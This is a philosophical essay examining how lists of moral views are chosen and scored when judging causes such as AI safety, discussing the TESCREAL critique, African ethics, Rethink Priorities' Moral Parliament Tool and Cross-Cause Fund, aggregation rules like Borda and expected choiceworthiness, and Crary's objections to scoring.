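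Movements also draw on more than one source. Effective altruism took a great deal from Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief. Tracing the movement back through Singer instead of Huxley gives a different account of what it inherited. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the lineage. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the whole account highly polemical and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI.

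Gebru and Torres have better evidence that the same people appear in several of these movements. Nick Bostrom, who wrote one of longtermism's founding papers, and Yudkowsky were both part of the early Extropian movement. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two institutes concerned with existential risk. But the amount of overlap depends on who is counted, and Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article. The first definition covers people who endorse most or all of the seven ideologies, while the second covers anyone linked to more than one. By the second definition, someone who gives to malaria charities on effective altruist advice and reads LessWrong is a TESCREAList, even if they have never thought about posthumans.

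The evidence about discriminatory attitudes also concerns particular people. Torres uncovered an old email to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than White people. Bostrom apologised, though Torres says the apology did not withdraw the claim. Kemp's co-author Cremer reported that effective altruist leaders had tested a system for scoring members of the community, which deducted points for having an IQ below 120 and for working on global poverty or climate change.

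These reports are uncomfortable. They bear directly on what some influential people have believed or valued, so the history of eugenics adds little to them. But to show that such attitudes are widespread among people who build AI or try to make it safe, we would need a sample of those people rather than a few cases that critics have picked out.

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Brennan, appeared in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. It argues against the critics, mainly Torres, but supports their point about shared premises. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet Brennan points out that both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". Brennan compares them to Republicans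 and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to have a lot in common.

Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can find the arguments about AI risk convincing and still reject transhumanism. Effective altruists disagreed about longtermism in the EA Survey, which supports Brennan, since we would expect them to agree about it if the seven ideologies made up a single creed.

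Brennan also claims that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might drive us extinct within 30 years will worry about it, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is plausible when the question is whether to worry, but much less plausible when it is how much to give up for a small reduction in the risk. In the grant example, counting future people made the benefit more than a million times larger.

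Brennan's concession about shared premises may help the critics more than the whole genealogy does. The view that our descendants *should* spread across the stars is a moral claim. If the people who want to stop AI and the people who want to speed it up both accept it, neither side has much reason to challenge it, and someone who lists the moral views in their debates may never find one that rejects it. Whatever Huxley believed, rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists have overlapping members and assumptions, so no one should count their agreement that AI is important as three independent judgments.

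Their plans may still be good. Bristow and colleagues record the reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever one thinks of the other opinions of those who developed the idea. The grant illustrates this because it does well on a person-affecting view, which requires no premise about the stars.

### Does neglecting African ethics make a list worse?

The TESCREAL argument is about what a community believes. Critics of narrow lists may have a better argument about what people have not read. In *A Duty to Explore African Ethics?*, Wareham (2017) observes that scholars often point out how little attention ethical theory pays to African morality, but seldom argue that the neglect is unjustified. Wareham argues that it is both an epistemic fault, because it leaves us knowing less than we could, and an ethical one, and that moral theorists therefore have a duty to seek out African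 moral ideas and engage with them.

The epistemic half makes sense given how moral philosophers usually work. They test general principles against judgements about cases, and revise whichever seem less secure. If nearly all the judgements come from one part of the world, a theory can fit them very well but fit few judgements from elsewhere. Wareham uses the story of the blind men who each describe a different part of an elephant, and whose reports are closer to the truth when combined. Wareham thinks African intuitions could similarly supply what is missing, force changes to existing theories, and even lead to theories better than the Western ones. To map these intuitions, Wareham recommends Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several kinds of intuition, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

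The ethical half concerns fairness to the people whose ideas go unheard. Wareham draws on the idea of *epistemic injustice*, a wrong done to someone as a knower. In one form, a marginalised group can develop and express its moral ideas perfectly well among its own members, but more advantaged people cannot understand those ideas.

The epistemic half also applies to lists of moral views, in one respect more easily than to moral theory. The elephant story assumes that everyone is touching the same animal. If African and Western traditions disagree about fundamentals, there may be no way to combine them, which is a problem for a theorist who wants a single true theory. A robustness test avoids this problem because it only requires considering the views one at a time.

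*Ubuntu* is a southern African ethical idea that people often sum up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. On many interpretations, it puts the quality of relationships within a community at the centre of ethics. Counting future lives doesn't measure that quality, and neither does asking whether the grant violates anyone's rights. Ubuntu might support the foundation's grant in the earlier example, or support it only if the people at risk have some part in the decision, but the foundation can't judge this if nobody there has studied ubuntu.

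In another respect, the duty is weaker for a foundation than for the moral theorists Wareham addresses, whose job is to work out what morality requires. A foundation has grants to make, and the same reasoning would also oblige it to study Confucian, Islamic, Andean and many other ethical traditions, though nobody can study them all before acting.

How many moral views a foundation studies should depend on what it claims. It doesn't need to study more if it says only that a grant looks good on the three views its staff know well. Claiming that the grant is good on nearly every moral view requires wider reading, because that claim covers views the staff haven't read. If there is time to add only one or two views, the formula for correlated opinions suggests choosing those least like the ones already studied, since a fourth variety of utilitarianism would add very little to three others.

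Wareham's argument also implies that the fault extends beyond effective altruism, because it is a criticism of moral theory in general. People in AI safety took most of their moral theories from English-language philosophy. If philosophers in that tradition neglect African ethics, AI safety has inherited that neglect, and a committee of outside philosophers might well repeat it.

Recruitment may not be the remedy, since a White atheist in Oxford can read African philosophy, and a Nigerian engineer at an AI company may know no moral theory except utilitarianism. But if Wareham is right that advantaged people sometimes fail to understand what marginalised people are saying, reading will not always be enough. The list might then include ubuntu but describe it incorrectly, and the people who live by it would be the most likely to notice.

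## How a list of moral views is put together

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism, has published a list of moral views on a public website as part of its Moral Parliament Tool, which makes the list easier to criticise. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) had already set out the idea of a moral parliament.

### Which views are on the list

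Rethink Priorities calls its entries *worldviews*, because each combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk. The write-up lists nine, six of which are forms of consequentialism: total utilitarianism; total welfarist consequentialism, which values flourishing as well as pleasure; negative utilitarianism, which counts the relief of suffering but not the creation of happiness; and short-termist, person-affecting and risk-averse versions. The others are Kantianism, egalitarianism and common sense.

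None of the nine views is religious, and none comes from African or Asian philosophy. Virtue ethics is also missing, although about 8 per cent of effective altruists chose it in the 2019 survey, more than twice as many as chose deontology. So are libertarianism and contractualism (the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject). The write-up doesn't print the tool's full menu, so the tool may include some of these, but the examples still show which disagreements its makers had in mind.

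The list's makers said they wanted "positions about which many in the EA community might be uncertain". This makes sense for a donor, who gains nothing from delegates for a view they give no credence. It works less well for a robustness test. If a view gets onto the list only when effective altruists already take it seriously, the test will miss any view that they have wrongly dismissed or never encountered.

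The same team drew up a very different list for health authorities that want to take the public's values into account. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues adapt the software and invent six participants. These are a utilitarian, a libertarian, a "social engineer" who wants to maximise the health of future societies, someone who wants to rescue whoever is in most immediate danger, someone who wants every individual to have the freedom and resources to flourish, and someone who wants to make up for past injustices in healthcare.

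These views disagree in ways that the nine may not. Given five ways to spend money on COVID-19, the libertarian strongly disfavours enforcing mask mandates and prefers a campaign to encourage vaccination. A libertarian would presumably also have a view on requiring AI developers to apply for licences. The six are only illustrations, as most people's lists are, but the healthcare list still has no religious participant, even though one of its example budgets includes family-planning education and a campaign to stop girls marrying young, where religious disagreement is easy to foresee.

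### From a moral view to a score

Each worldview in the original tool has scores between 0 (no importance) and 1 (full importance) under five headings:

- Beneficiaries: how much humans and various kinds of animals matter.
- Population: how much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist later.
- Effect type: how creating good things compares with preventing bad ones.
- Value type: how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice and equity contribute to the value of an outcome.
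- Risk: how willing to be to risk failure or harm for the sake of a better result.

A hedonistic consequentialist gives full weight to pleasure and pain, gives no weight to flourishing, and values animals according to their capacity to feel. A welfarist weighs pleasure and flourishing equally and gives animals much lower scores, on the assumption that they can't flourish in the relevant sense. The list's makers fill in the Kantian's scores the same way.

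The delegates judge 19 imaginary charity projects, which the makers designed to bring out differences between worldviews. They include a tuberculosis programme, a shrimp welfare campaign, Lawyers for Chickens, Artists without Borders and several projects to prevent catastrophes. Each project has a breakdown of who benefits and how, and a *scale*, which is roughly how much good it would do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who fully valued everything it did.

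The software multiplies the two sets of numbers together. Suppose a charity has a scale of 1,000 and that 90 per cent of its benefits go to humans and 10 per cent to birds and mammals. Under a worldview in which humans score 1 and birds and mammals score 0.3, 93 per cent of those benefits count, for a total of 930. If half the benefits go to people who don't yet exist, and such people score 0, the total falls to 465. A final adjustment covers the chances that the charity achieves nothing, does far better than expected or makes things worse.

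Since importance can't fall below 0, a worldview can give a benefit no weight but can't count it as a harm. A project gets a negative score only if whoever described it included some harm or a chance of backfiring. This limits the tool's use as a robustness test, which depends on whether scores are positive or negative. A project might score positively under ten worldviews simply because nobody entered the effect that people who hold one of them would object to.

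Even experts can find it hard to get a view's scores right. The tool's page on total welfarist consequentialism describes the view as aiming to minimise everyone's unhappiness. Lawyers for Chickens gets the highest score of the nine projects shown, 137. The tuberculosis programme gets 54, and Artists without Borders and a vault for the world's books both get zero. The description and the zeros fit negative utilitarianism better than they fit a view that values flourishing as much as pleasure. This may be a slip in one entry, but a user who picked the view by its name might not notice that its delegates were voting according to a different one.

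### A parliament of effective altruists

The 2019 survey was used to fill a parliament meant to represent the effective altruism movement. Utilitarians hold two thirds of the seats, and a quarter of them are negative utilitarians. Total utilitarianism and total welfarist consequentialism have the most delegates, while short-termist, person-affecting and risk-averse forms of consequentialism have fewer.

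The remaining third of the seats go to views further from standard utilitarianism. Many of those seats belong to egalitarians, whom the makers included to represent effective altruists concerned mainly with animals. That is an odd use of the word, since most egalitarians care about inequality between people. Someone reading the seat count would think the parliament had a large bloc worried about poverty and injustice.

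The makers then had this parliament choose among nine projects, three each for global health, animals and global catastrophic risks. They kept the same delegates and changed only the decision rule.

| Rule | How it works | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Follow the worldview with the most delegates | Projects on catastrophic risks |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Average the scores, weighted by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
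| Ranked choice | Delegates rank the projects and one wins | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | Each delegate approves any budget above a threshold | A mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share of the money | A wide mixture |
| Nash bargaining | Worldviews have shares but can strike deals | A wide mixture |

A moral marketplace resembles what some large donors already do. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars by roughly splitting donations in proportion to their credence in each moral view. A donor who does this can fund AI safety without claiming that every view supports it, because each share of the money needs to be justified only by the view it is assigned to.

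A critic who corrects the delegates' weights may change the budget less than someone who changes the rule for combining their views. Rethink Priorities staff have said they were struck by how much the rule matters, and by how well work on animal welfare holds up under many kinds of uncertainty, because it combines a high chance of success with a huge scale. The result for animal welfare could be a discovery, but it could also partly reflect a choice of worldviews by and for a movement in which nearly half the members are vegetarian or vegan.

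Another weakness of My Favourite Theory is that its verdict depends on how finely the list divides similar views. Suppose 60 per cent of the delegates are consequentialists and 40 per cent are Kantians. If the list treats consequentialism as one view, the consequentialists win. If it splits them equally into three varieties, each has only 20 per cent and the Kantians win, even though no delegate has changed their mind.

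Giving every worldview the same number of delegates creates the opposite problem, because a family of views gains weight when it is divided into more entries. If the nine named worldviews were the full list, consequentialists would hold six of the nine seats before anyone had judged how plausible consequentialism is.

### Multiplying one number by ten

The Cassandra Fund is an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats so that governments will pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis programme and more than ten times that of the shrimp campaign. Yet most worldviews don't rate it highly, and none ranks it first; total utilitarianism ranks it sixth. It also does badly in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, whether the method is expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining or approval voting.

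Rethink Priorities then increased the fund's scale tenfold and kept the moral views the same. Many more worldviews strongly favoured the fund. It won support under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though still not under approval voting. Person-affecting consequentialists, who give no weight to future people, didn't change their assessment.

Approval voting is the closest of these rules to a robustness test, because it favors options that are acceptable on many views over options that are enormously important on a few. The fund's failure under that rule shows that a project can do very well on average without broad support. It doesn't show that AI safety research lacks broad support, because the Cassandra Fund is a publicity campaign about existential threats in general, and the makers invented its chances of success.

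A tenfold error in the scale would be easy to make, because estimating the scale means guessing how long humanity would survive after a catastrophe that the fund averted, how well people would live, and how much credit the fund deserves. The makers admit that different guesses lead to widely different scales, and say they chose defaults that gave an intuitive ranking of the projects under each worldview. That is sensible for a teaching tool, but the rankings partly reflect what the makers expected, so they can't serve as independent evidence of what each worldview implies.

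Other changes to the factual assumptions affect the rankings just as much. If the Cassandra Fund can't backfire and has a 10 per cent chance of success, it comes first under about half the worldviews, even with a fairly modest scale. If the scale of Artists without Borders is raised far enough, it comes first under almost every worldview, the exception being negative utilitarianism. The makers conclude that, *given the views popular in effective altruism*, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral uncertainty.

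Consequentialists give weight to the size of a project's effects, so an error about that size will strongly affect the verdict of a moral parliament full of them. A view on which only the consent of the people affected matters would give the same verdict at any scale. A broader list of views might therefore make the verdict on a plan less sensitive to guesses about the far future, an advantage unrelated to fairness.

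### How far the defence goes

The makers have a good defence against much of this. Users can change every score and, according to Clatterbuck and colleagues, add new headings, so someone who thinks the tool misdescribes Kant can correct it. The parliament of effective altruists was only meant to describe that community. The makers also say they spent many hours trying to agree on the numbers and often found several plausible ways to represent the same view.

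Most importantly, they don't claim that any budget is robust. They found that no budget was clearly best for the parliament of effective altruists, so they didn't use a narrow list of moral views to claim a decisive result.

However, adjusting a list helps only with faults that the user can recognise. Someone who has never heard of ubuntu won't add it, and people who trust the makers enough to use the tool will presumably accept many of the default numbers, as most of us do with software.

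In May 2026, the organisation began using a related model to divide up real donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund (Rethink Priorities, 2026) splits the money among eight existing funds working on global health, animals and catastrophic risks, including one for AI safety. The model uses 14 worldviews and nine decision rules. Staff assign a credence to each rule and then average the budgets that the rules recommend, so that the result doesn't depend entirely on one rule.

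The fourteen worldviews may not represent fourteen different moral views, because each combines moral and factual commitments. Two of them could share an ethical theory and differ only about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The announcement describes four components: the relative value of things such as a year of human life and a year of animal suffering, the weight given to future periods, the attitude to risk, and a discount for the chance of an AI catastrophe. None of these covers justice or rights, although the older tool did include a score for justice.

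The choice of funds also narrows the question. The organisation aimed to include at least one fund for each major cause that effective altruists focus on, and American charity law stopped it from including political giving. It plans to add work on climate change and on protecting democracy.

The model's adjustability is a weaker defence here, because people who give to the pooled fund mostly accept the organisation's own credences. But those who give more than $500,000 can submit a preferred split. Anyone can work out their own split with a free quiz, the Donor Compass, and the organisation publishes its inputs.

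A list of moral views can be judged by its contents as well as by who compiled it. Nick Laing, one of the readers who criticised the project, used an AI model to classify the researchers' earlier work, and complained that half had been strong advocates for animals while none seemed to specialise in global health. Marcus Davis, the chief executive, replied that those researchers weren't the main contributors, and that people from every cause had accused the team of favouring the others. He accepted that the choice of staff affects the result, but asked for examples of wrong inputs.

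Vasco Grilo pointed out a view that the quiz left out. Users could say that animals don't matter at all, or that they matter much less than humans, which gave a shrimp 0.1 per cent of a human's weight. Someone who weighed animals by their number of neurons would give a shrimp about a thousandth of that, and no answer matched this view. Davis agreed that more options of this kind could be useful, though he thought that such users should switch to the advanced mode. Grilo's criticism is much easier to act on than Laing's. It also suggests that a team can miss views even in an area where critics think it has too many specialists.

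Davis told Laing that he wanted the model to include more moral theories, though adding them might not change its recommendations.

### Two lists by philosophers

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have also had to choose which views to discuss. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord take their examples mostly from English-language moral philosophy: utilitarianism against rules that forbid killing, equality against total welfare, and total utilitarianism against rival views about population. They don't offer a set of worldviews to choose from, but they closely examine a problem that the Rethink Priorities tool mostly avoids, which is that some theories don't assign numerical values to options.

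A moral theory may rank killing as worse than lying, and lying as worse than rudeness, without specifying by how much. The book adapts a voting method, the *Borda rule*, for such theories. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. We multiply these points by our credence in the theory, add the results across theories, and choose the option with the highest total. We can then include theories that nobody could fairly describe with scores between 0 and 1.

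The rule has a drawback that bears on the complaint about narrow questions, which is that adding an option can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in a view that ranks a malaria charity above an AI safety group, and 40 per cent in a view that ranks the AI group higher. The malaria charity wins by 0.2 to −0.2. Now a second AI group applies for the money, and both views rank it slightly below the first. The 60 per cent view still ranks the malaria charity first, but the 40 per cent view now ranks it last of three. The malaria charity's total rises to 0.4 and the first AI group's rises to 0.8, so the first AI group wins.

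Under some rules for combining moral views, adding an option can change the result even if no moral view changes and nobody prefers the new option. A community that proposes many similar AI projects could therefore influence the result without changing the list of views. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord modify one such rule to reduce the influence of near-copies, but someone still has to decide which options count as copies.

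The book also considers *nihilism*, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If nihilism gives every option a value of zero, adding it to a list changes nothing. If instead it gives options no value at all, any average that includes it is undefined, no matter how little credence it has.

Ord's list in *The Precipice* has a different purpose, which is to give five reasons for caring about existential risk, each from a different moral starting point. An existential catastrophe could kill or harm everyone alive today. It would destroy the future that humanity might have had. It would also betray earlier generations, who began projects and built institutions that they trusted their descendants to carry on, an idea Ord takes partly from the conservative thinker Edmund Burke. Fourth, Ord treats humanity as if it were a single person with virtues and vices, and judges its neglect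 of such risks reckless and imprudent. Finally, we may be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case losing us would have cosmic significance.

These five ideas cover a wider range than critics of effective altruism tend to acknowledge. Two of them, the debt to the past and the virtues of a civilisation, are not about maximising anything. A religious conservative could accept the debt to the past without giving any weight to the number of future people.

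All five are reasons in favour, though, because Ord was explaining why someone might care about existential risk. He had no need to list views on which extinction might not matter or might even be good. The five reasons can show that concern about these risks doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but they can't serve as a robustness test, which has to include views that might count against the plan. They also support the goal of reducing these risks more than any particular way of doing it. People who want to fund AI safety research, ban advanced AI or put every laboratory under surveillance can all cite the same five reasons.

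Ord also helped write *Moral Uncertainty* and the paper on moral parliaments, and he and William MacAskill both helped found effective altruism. When lists share authors, they represent fewer independent opinions than there are lists.

### When more views change nothing

A longer list of moral views may not change any decisions under expected choiceworthiness, although critics who ask for one usually expect it to.

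Suppose a donor has to choose between two plans. Plan A saves 1,000 people now. Plan B lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With eight billion people alive, Plan B saves 80 of them in expectation. If extinction would also prevent 10^14 future lives, Plan B saves a million of those in expectation.

On a person-affecting view, Plan A is better by 1,000 lives to 80. On total utilitarianism, Plan B is better by about a million to 1,000. Let *p* be the donor's credence in total utilitarianism, and suppose the rest goes to the person-affecting view. Plan A is worth 1,000 lives on both views. The expected value of Plan B is

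80 + 1,000,000*p*.

This exceeds 1,000 when *p* is greater than 920/1,000,000, or about 0.1 per cent. A donor who is 99.8 per cent sure that total utilitarianism is wrong should still choose Plan B.

Now suppose that the donor starts with 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, takes the critics' advice and spends a year reading. Afterwards, the donor has 1 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and divides the other 99 per cent among fifteen views, including Kantian, Catholic and Confucian ones. If all fifteen value the plans as the person-affecting view does, Plan B's expected value drops from 100,080 lives to 10,080, which is still ten times that of Plan A. The critics were right that the original list left out fourteen views, but adding them does not change the donor's decision.

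A longer list would change the decision only if it pushed credence in total utilitarianism below 0.1 per cent or included a view with similarly large stakes on the other side. Suppose the donor has credence *q* in a view that counts each future life as a loss equal in size to the gain under total utilitarianism. Plan B is then worth 80 + 1,000,000(*p* − *q*), and if *p* and *q* are equal, Plan A wins easily. Under this method, leaving out one view with enormous stakes matters more than leaving out fourteen with modest stakes.

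The threshold also depends heavily on a guess about how many people will live in the future. With 10^12 future people instead of 10^14, it rises to 9.2 per cent, and many donors would fall below it. With 10^16, the low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite, it drops to less than one in 100,000.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that this pattern doesn't depend on one particular set of numbers. They consider someone who is unsure how to rank outcomes with different numbers of lives. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value pushes this person towards the option that ranks best on total utilitarianism or on *critical-level* views, which count a new life as a gain only if it goes better than some fixed standard. This can happen even when the person has little credence in those views, because the value of an outcome on them keeps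 growing with the number of people in it, while on many rival views it grows much more slowly or not at all.

Something similar happens in the Cross-Cause Fund's model. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities explained that projects against catastrophes score very highly under any worldview that puts meaningful weight on effects more than 500 years away. The model's 14 worldviews moderate this, because some put no weight on such effects. Risk aversion can also reduce support for these projects. Under a very cautious worldview that gives the far future just 1 per cent weight, a catastrophe fund may get no support if it has a high enough chance of making extinction more likely.

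The arithmetic for Plans A and B assumes that we can compare values across moral views, and in particular that saving a life now is worth the same on both views. This is a fairly natural assumption for these two views, since they agree that saving a living person is good and disagree mainly about people who may never exist. It is much less natural for a view on which Plan B's merit depends mainly on whether anyone consented to it.

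*Moral Uncertainty* offers another method for theories that measure how much better one option is than another but have no common unit. It rescales each theory's values to have the same variance across the available options, so no theory wins just because its numbers are large. With only two plans, the gap between A and B is then equally wide on both views. Plan B wins only if the donor gives total utilitarianism more than 50 per cent credence, which is more than 500 times the previous threshold.

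Reading more widely could easily change a person's choice under this method. If a donor spent a year reading the critics' books and their credence in total utilitarianism fell from 60 to 40 per cent, they would switch from Plan B to Plan A, provided that the views they had come to take seriously all favoured saving the 1,000.

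## Moral concerns that are lost when views are turned into scores

Methods for combining moral views usually need a number for every option under each view. Even someone who has spent a year reading Kantian, Catholic and Confucian ethics has to convert each view into a form the method can use, and Crary's criticism applies to that step. If she is right, a list of a hundred views could be as narrow as a list of three, because whoever wrote it described every view from the same neutral standpoint, as a measure of how good outcomes are.

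### Crary's argument

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary traces effective altruism's method to an idea that utilitarians take from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that thinking morally means adopting the "point of view of the universe". This requires setting aside our own feelings and attachments and considering everyone's well-being from outside. From this point of view, a child dying abroad has the same claim on us as a child drowning in a nearby pond, and it seems to make sense to ask which option would do the most good overall.

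Crary objects that this standpoint hides much of what matters. She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch for the view that values are real features of the world, but that we need a suitable sensibility to notice them. For example, someone with no sense of what gives offence could write down every word spoken at a dinner party and still be unable to pick out the rude remarks, which may have nothing in common except that they are rude. Crary thinks that much of social life, including injustice, is like this, and that people who have suffered an injustice, or who appreciate what it is like, are better placed to recognise it than a neutral observer.

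Crary then attacks the idea of doing the most good. Suppose a charity has promised a village a well, and finds that it could help more people by spending the money elsewhere. A consequentialist would say that keeping the promise leads to a worse result. Crary denies this because she sees benevolence as one virtue among several, and justice sometimes requires giving people what we owe them instead of what would benefit people most. If keeping the promise is right, she thinks, nothing worse has happened. She quotes Foot's remark that "we have found this end within morality", meaning that promoting others' good is one of the things a good person aims at, not an external standard for judging every act. If there is no such standard, a ranking of charities by the total good they do doesn't measure anything.

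Economists and political theorists had already complained that effective altruists favour simple projects with measurable short-term results. Crary's example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations in 2019. At least eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Effective altruists replied that with better tools they could evaluate political movements too. Crary thinks better tools would not help, because a neutral observer can't describe an unjust society well enough to say what a campaign against it has achieved.

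Crary finally turns to effective altruist organisations' efforts to recruit a wider range of people and make room for their ideas. Some of those people may have learned from feminist, anti-colonial or disability theory that nobody can understand society from a neutral standpoint, and Crary argues that the movement would have to give up its principles to accept this. The critics considered earlier argue that a narrow community produces a narrow list, whereas Crary argues that a narrow method limits what newcomers can contribute. Her argument gives a reason to expect exclusion, but she doesn't count how many people have left or stayed away.

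Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) extends the argument to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Philosophers in that field ask whether adding happy people makes the world better. Crary thinks that the question has no coherent answer in the abstract, and that its puzzles should be dissolved instead of solved. In the example of the foundation's grant, total utilitarianism and the person-affecting view gave opposite answers. Crary would reject both, and adding ten more theories of population to the list wouldn't meet her objection, because they would all answer the same question. She also says that her objections "are not at base about" longtermism's origins among white men at an elite university, so it isn't fair to accuse her of the genetic fallacy.

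Much of Crary's argument depends on whether a person has to share an outlook to see what it reveals. An anthropologist can learn to recognise what the followers of a religion find sacrilegious without sharing their faith. If outsiders can learn to recognise injustice in the same way, then Crary has shown that analysts should spend a long time listening before they assign scores, which is less than she wants to show. She also says little about what to do when two people with well-developed sensibilities disagree, or how a foundation that can afford only one of two grants should choose.

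Her argument is a stronger objection to averaging than to a robustness test, because averaging requires an amount from every view and she denies that there is one. A robustness test requires only a yes or no, and a person with the sensibility she describes could presumably say whether making this grant to this group is right.

In *EA's abstract moral epistemology*, Bruers (2020) asked on the EA Forum whether anyone understood an earlier version of Crary's argument. A reader who had studied philosophy called it "a little impenetrable". Another replied that people can try to make the world better effectively, in a common-sense way, without a theory about the point of view of the universe. That is true of many donors, but much less true of anyone who compares causes by giving them numbers. Abraham Rowe, who had worked at effective altruist animal organisations, thought the movement had been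 very good for animals overall, but agreed that its early focus on corporate campaigns had probably led groups to neglect building communities of supporters. This supports Crary's complaint about the movement's priorities, but not her claim that it could never correct them.

### What happens to a Kantian

We can see what scoring leaves out without accepting Crary's theory of value. The Kantian in the Moral Parliament Tool gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. As Rethink Priorities describes her, she doesn't care about pleasure and pain, only about justice and equity. Because she considers duties not to harm people much stronger than duties to help them, she cares much more about averting bad outcomes than producing good ones, and she is highly averse to risk.

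That last step is mistaken because the scores turn a limit on what the Kantian may do into a strong preference for preventing disasters, whoever causes them. A duty not to harm forbids pushing someone into a river. Rescuing someone who has fallen in averts a bad outcome, but it is an act of benevolence, which Kantians treat as the weaker duty. This delegate could therefore support a project to prevent catastrophes that actual Kantians would not.

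The score of zero for animals is also disputable, because Christine Korsgaard, one of the best-known living Kantians, has written a book about our obligations to other animals.

A more basic problem is that no score can represent an absolute prohibition. Suppose an AI company wants to know how easily its model can change people's political opinions. It could test the model on volunteers, or on many more people who don't know they are in an experiment. Assume that all the benefits go to living people, that half of the benefits are gains in justice, and that the tool's other headings are left aside. If the volunteer study has a scale of 400 and the secret study has a scale of 1,000, the Kantian delegate scores them 200 and 500, and so prefers the secret study.

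The obvious repair is to enter the deception as a harm. Let *P* be the penalty and *s* the scale of the secret study, which now scores 0.5*s* − *P*. It beats the volunteer study whenever

*s* > 2(200 + *P*).

With a penalty of 1,000, a scale above 2,400 is enough. Any finite penalty has such a threshold, so this Kantian would approve of deceiving people if the study were large enough. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, however much we would gain by it.

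*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a deontological agent, which shows how much more there is to such a view than a score. It forbids certain acts, including murder, torture and coercion, whatever their expected benefits. It distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. It also lets people pursue their own goals within these limits, even if they could do more good another way. A ranking by score cannot represent that permission, since it always puts one option first.

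Under the constitution, it also matters who is acting. An agent may not break a moral rule even to prevent others from breaking it more often. If a company could stop a rival from deceiving fifty people by deceiving five itself, a method that counts deceptions would recommend it, but the constitution would forbid it because the company would be doing the deceiving.

Scores can also leave out consent. Suppose one study uses volunteers and another uses people who don't know they are subjects. If both groups go through the same experience and the studies produce the same benefits, the two studies get the same score unless someone has added consent as a separate item to score.

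Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* does add a heading for personal autonomy, as part of the adaptation for healthcare. The detailed numbers that Clatterbuck and colleagues give for it show that a new heading may not be enough. Their libertarian gives autonomy a weight of 1 and general well-being a weight of 0.2. They enter mask mandates as −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for well-being, because the entries under a heading have to add up to 1. The libertarian's score under this heading is then

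1 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.04.

A voluntary vaccination campaign gets 0.36, so the libertarian ranks the mask mandate much lower, as the makers intended. But the mandate's score is still positive, and it has no negative entries under the other headings, so its total is positive too. That does little harm when delegates are dividing up a budget, but a robustness test would count the libertarian as favouring compulsory masks.

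Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that many moral views contain absolute prohibitions that "shouldn't be modeled as simple utility subtractions", and suspect that their method may not be able to represent some deontological views. In the write-up of the original tool, Rethink Priorities says that deontologists might also behave differently from consequentialists in a moral parliament. One reason is that a delegate who bargains may have to give up something in one vote to gain something in another. A consequentialist can accept one wrong to prevent two, but an agent who followed the constitution could not.

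Scoring is also common outside effective altruism. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human values, adjusts the credence in each ethical theory to suit the situation, but it still scores actions under each theory and averages the scores, weighted by credence.

### Care, character and redress

*Care ethics* starts from relationships of dependence and emphasizes attention to particular people's needs. A scorer who wanted to include it would probably give extra weight to friends and relatives. But someone looking after their sick mother usually thinks that she is their mother and that her care falls to them, not that her pain matters forty times as much as a stranger's. The extra weight may produce the right decision, but it misstates the reason for it. It would also imply that they should leave her if they could relieve enough pain elsewhere.

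Turning virtue ethics into scores leaves out the agent's character. Suppose two companies fund the same safety research, one because its directors are worried and the other to distract from a scandal. The research is equally good, so a score based on results would be the same for both. Many people who believe in virtue ethics would say that the first company acted well and the second did not. They would also care whether the people involved were honest and had the courage to publish unwelcome results.

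Scoring moral views can leave out the history that matters to justice between groups. To represent the healthcare participant who wants to make up for past injustices, Clatterbuck and colleagues give a weight of 1 to the worst-off 1 per cent of people, 0.9 to the next 9 per cent, 0.3 to the next 40 per cent and 0.1 to the better-off half, and add a preference for systemic change. These weights depend on how badly off people are, not on who wronged whom. A patient in poor health because a hospital turned her grandparents away for their race gets the same weight as one in equally poor health through bad luck. The resulting priorities may look right in a country where the worst-off people are mostly victims of past injustice, but they follow from concern for the worst off rather than from any debt owed for past wrongs.

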